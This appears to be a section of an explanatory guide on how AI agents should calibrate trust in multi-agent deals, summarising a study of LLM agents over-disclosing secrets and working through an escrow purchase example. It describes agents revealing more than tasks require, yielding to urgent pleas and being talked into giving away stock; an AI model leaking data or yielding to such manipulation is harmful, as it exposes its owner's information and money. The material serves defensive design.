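A partner can be credible without needing to see everything the agent knows. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when more trust also means more disclosure. One agent held sensitive information, and another asked it for help. For example, a project manager might need a team's total payroll for a budget, but not each person's name and salary.

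The researchers ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. They set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and some prompts put this into words, such as "you trust Jay very much". They mainly measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the minimum the task required.

The table shows this rate for the four models in one of the three software frameworks tested. The last two columns show the effect of two defences, which the researchers tested on only two models.

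| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust | High trust, secrets split between agents | High trust, guardian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 38% | 36% |

The researchers measured how strongly disclosure depended on trust by calculating the variance of the three rates, which they call authorisation drift. It was 0.078 for Llama and 0.024 for GPT. The framework also affected the results. With DeepSeek in a framework called AutoGen, the over-exposure rate was already 38 percent at low trust and rose to 56 percent at high trust.

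One defence split a secret between several agents so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other had a guardian agent check messages before they went out. Both reduced over-exposure at high trust, but splitting secrets raised it at low trust, from 12 to 21 percent for DeepSeek. The researchers attribute the rise to extra messages that their strict measure counted as slight exposure.

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust improves task success but increases leaks. Their evidence that it increases leaks is stronger, although their trust setting also loosened the rules on refusing requests and adding detail, so some of the increase was built into the experiment. Their evidence that trust improves task success is weak. The success rates they report for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates, and they describe no separate way of measuring success. In one scenario, an employee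 needs the password to a burning warehouse to rescue the gold inside. Sharing the password would count as a leak under a strict measure, even though the task depends on it.

An agent should not rely on one trust score for every decision about a partner. The owner can list the information and permissions each task requires, and the agent should give a partner no more than that, however good the partner's record. A translator, for example, needs the product descriptions but not the customer list. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a cryptographic proof that shows an agent has enough money for a purchase without revealing its full budget. This would stop a seller from raising the price to match the budget.

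### Decide when to check, stop or ask a human

Checks are especially useful when the partner's incentives change, such as before an unusually large order or the final order. The agent should also make some checks at random, because a partner that can predict them may behave well only when it expects one.

How often an agent should make random checks depends on whether its partner can start again under a new name. Suppose a seller gains $10 each time it substitutes inferior goods. If it would lose $150 in future profit when caught, checking more than one order in 15 makes cheating unprofitable. If it can return under a new name and lose only $60, the agent has to check more than one in six.

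Models react so differently to a partner's failures that the owner should write explicit rules for how the agent responds. After an honest mistake, the agent could go back to checking every order. After a proven betrayal, it should immediately stop dealing with the partner and revoke the partner's access.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight for whole markets. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems could freeze a payment while they collected evidence, and people would review only the most difficult or important cases. A single owner can copy this arrangement. If a deal exceeds the agent's limit, or the seller asks for early payment, payment to a new bank account, or access it didn't need before, the agent should hold the payment and ask a person.

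Urgency is another good reason to pause. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the over-exposure rate was 41 percent for emergency or unexpected requests and 20 percent for overtly malicious ones, such as impersonation. The models seem to have resisted obvious attacks better than plausible pleas for help.

### Watch for drift

An agent's trust can change even if its owner doesn't change the settings. The model's developer may update it, and newer models sometimes treat partners very differently from older ones. The owner should repeat the tests with scripted partners whenever the model or its instructions change.

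It should also compare the agent's estimates with what happens. If the agent gave 50 orders a 90 percent chance of success, about 45 should succeed. If only 38 do, the agent is almost certainly too trusting, because a result that poor would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times.

To detect undertrust, the owner can have the agent accept a small random sample of the low-stakes deals it would normally refuse and record the results. Permissions also need regular review, since a partner may keep access long after the job that required it. Making permissions expire automatically is safer than relying on somebody to remember to revoke them.

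### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a shop needs 400 cotton bags. Its usual supplier charges $1,000. An unknown seller's agent offers the same bags for $800, payable in advance. The shop gains $200 if the bags arrive and loses $800 if they don't, so paying in advance makes sense only if the chance of delivery is above 80 percent. The owner has set a $100 limit on what the shop may lose on any new seller.

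The seller has 40 excellent reviews, but its account is three weeks old and every review is for a sale of less than $10. The seller could also open another account for free. The purchasing agent therefore ignores the reviews and uses the marketplace's 70 percent success rate for newcomers. That rate is too low to justify paying in advance, so the agent considers other terms.

The shop could pay in ten instalments of $80, each before a delivery of 40 bags, but this would add $50 in postage. Or it could use escrow for a $20 fee. For simplicity, the averages are based on a seller delivering either everything or nothing.

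| Terms | Seller delivers | Seller delivers nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $800 in advance | +$200 | −$800 | −$100 |
| Ten instalments | +$150 | −$80 | +$81 |
| Escrow | +$180 | −$20 | +$120 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Escrow is the best option, but the seller proposes an evaluator that the shop has never heard of. If that evaluator approved every delivery, the shop would lose $820 whenever the seller cheated, and would lose $120 per deal on average. So the agent insists on the marketplace's own escrow service. If the seller refused, the agent could offer instalments, which also keep the possible loss below $100.

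The seller's agent then asks for a login to the shop's stock system so that it can plan the delivery. The seller's agent needs only an address, a quantity and a date, so the purchasing agent sends those instead. Two days later, the seller says that its factory will close unless the shop releases the money that afternoon. The purchasing agent leaves the money in escrow and alerts the owner, who declines to release it.

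The bags arrive, and an employee counts them and tests a few before the escrow service pays the seller. The agent treats the marketplace's 70 percent rate as seven successes and three failures, so this success raises its estimate for the seller to 8/11, or 73 percent.

After six good orders, the estimate would be 81 percent, just above the threshold for paying in advance. But paying in advance would then earn an average of only $12.50, compared with $142.50 through escrow. Dropping escrow saves $20, which is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 2.5 percent. The seller would need more than 110 good orders in a row to reach that level. Because escrow costs only $20, the shop can trade with the seller long before it has any reason to trust the seller without escrow.

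### How cautious the default should be

The case for a cautious default is that cheats can look for agents that trust easily, and may return under new names after they succeed. Customers have already talked shopkeeping agents into giving away their stock. In the example, the shop would lose an average of $100 a deal if it paid every newcomer in advance, and one bad deal would cancel the gains from four good ones.

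Distrusting every agent also leads to worse results. If the shop received 50 similar offers a year and refused them all, it would give up about $6,000. In Chen's escape game, the model that constantly checked its teammates had the lowest score. Without gossip, the reasoning models tested by Zhu and colleagues earned nothing, although cooperating would have left everyone better off. Refusing was rational for each model given the information it had, so the remedy was to provide better information rather than to make the models more generous.

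By default, an agent should be strict about unprotected money and access but fairly willing to try new partners. If no protection is available, it should decide based on the stakes. It should refuse to pay the bag seller in advance, but an unprotected $200 payment for a translation worth $600 can still be a good bet if the owner's limit allows it.
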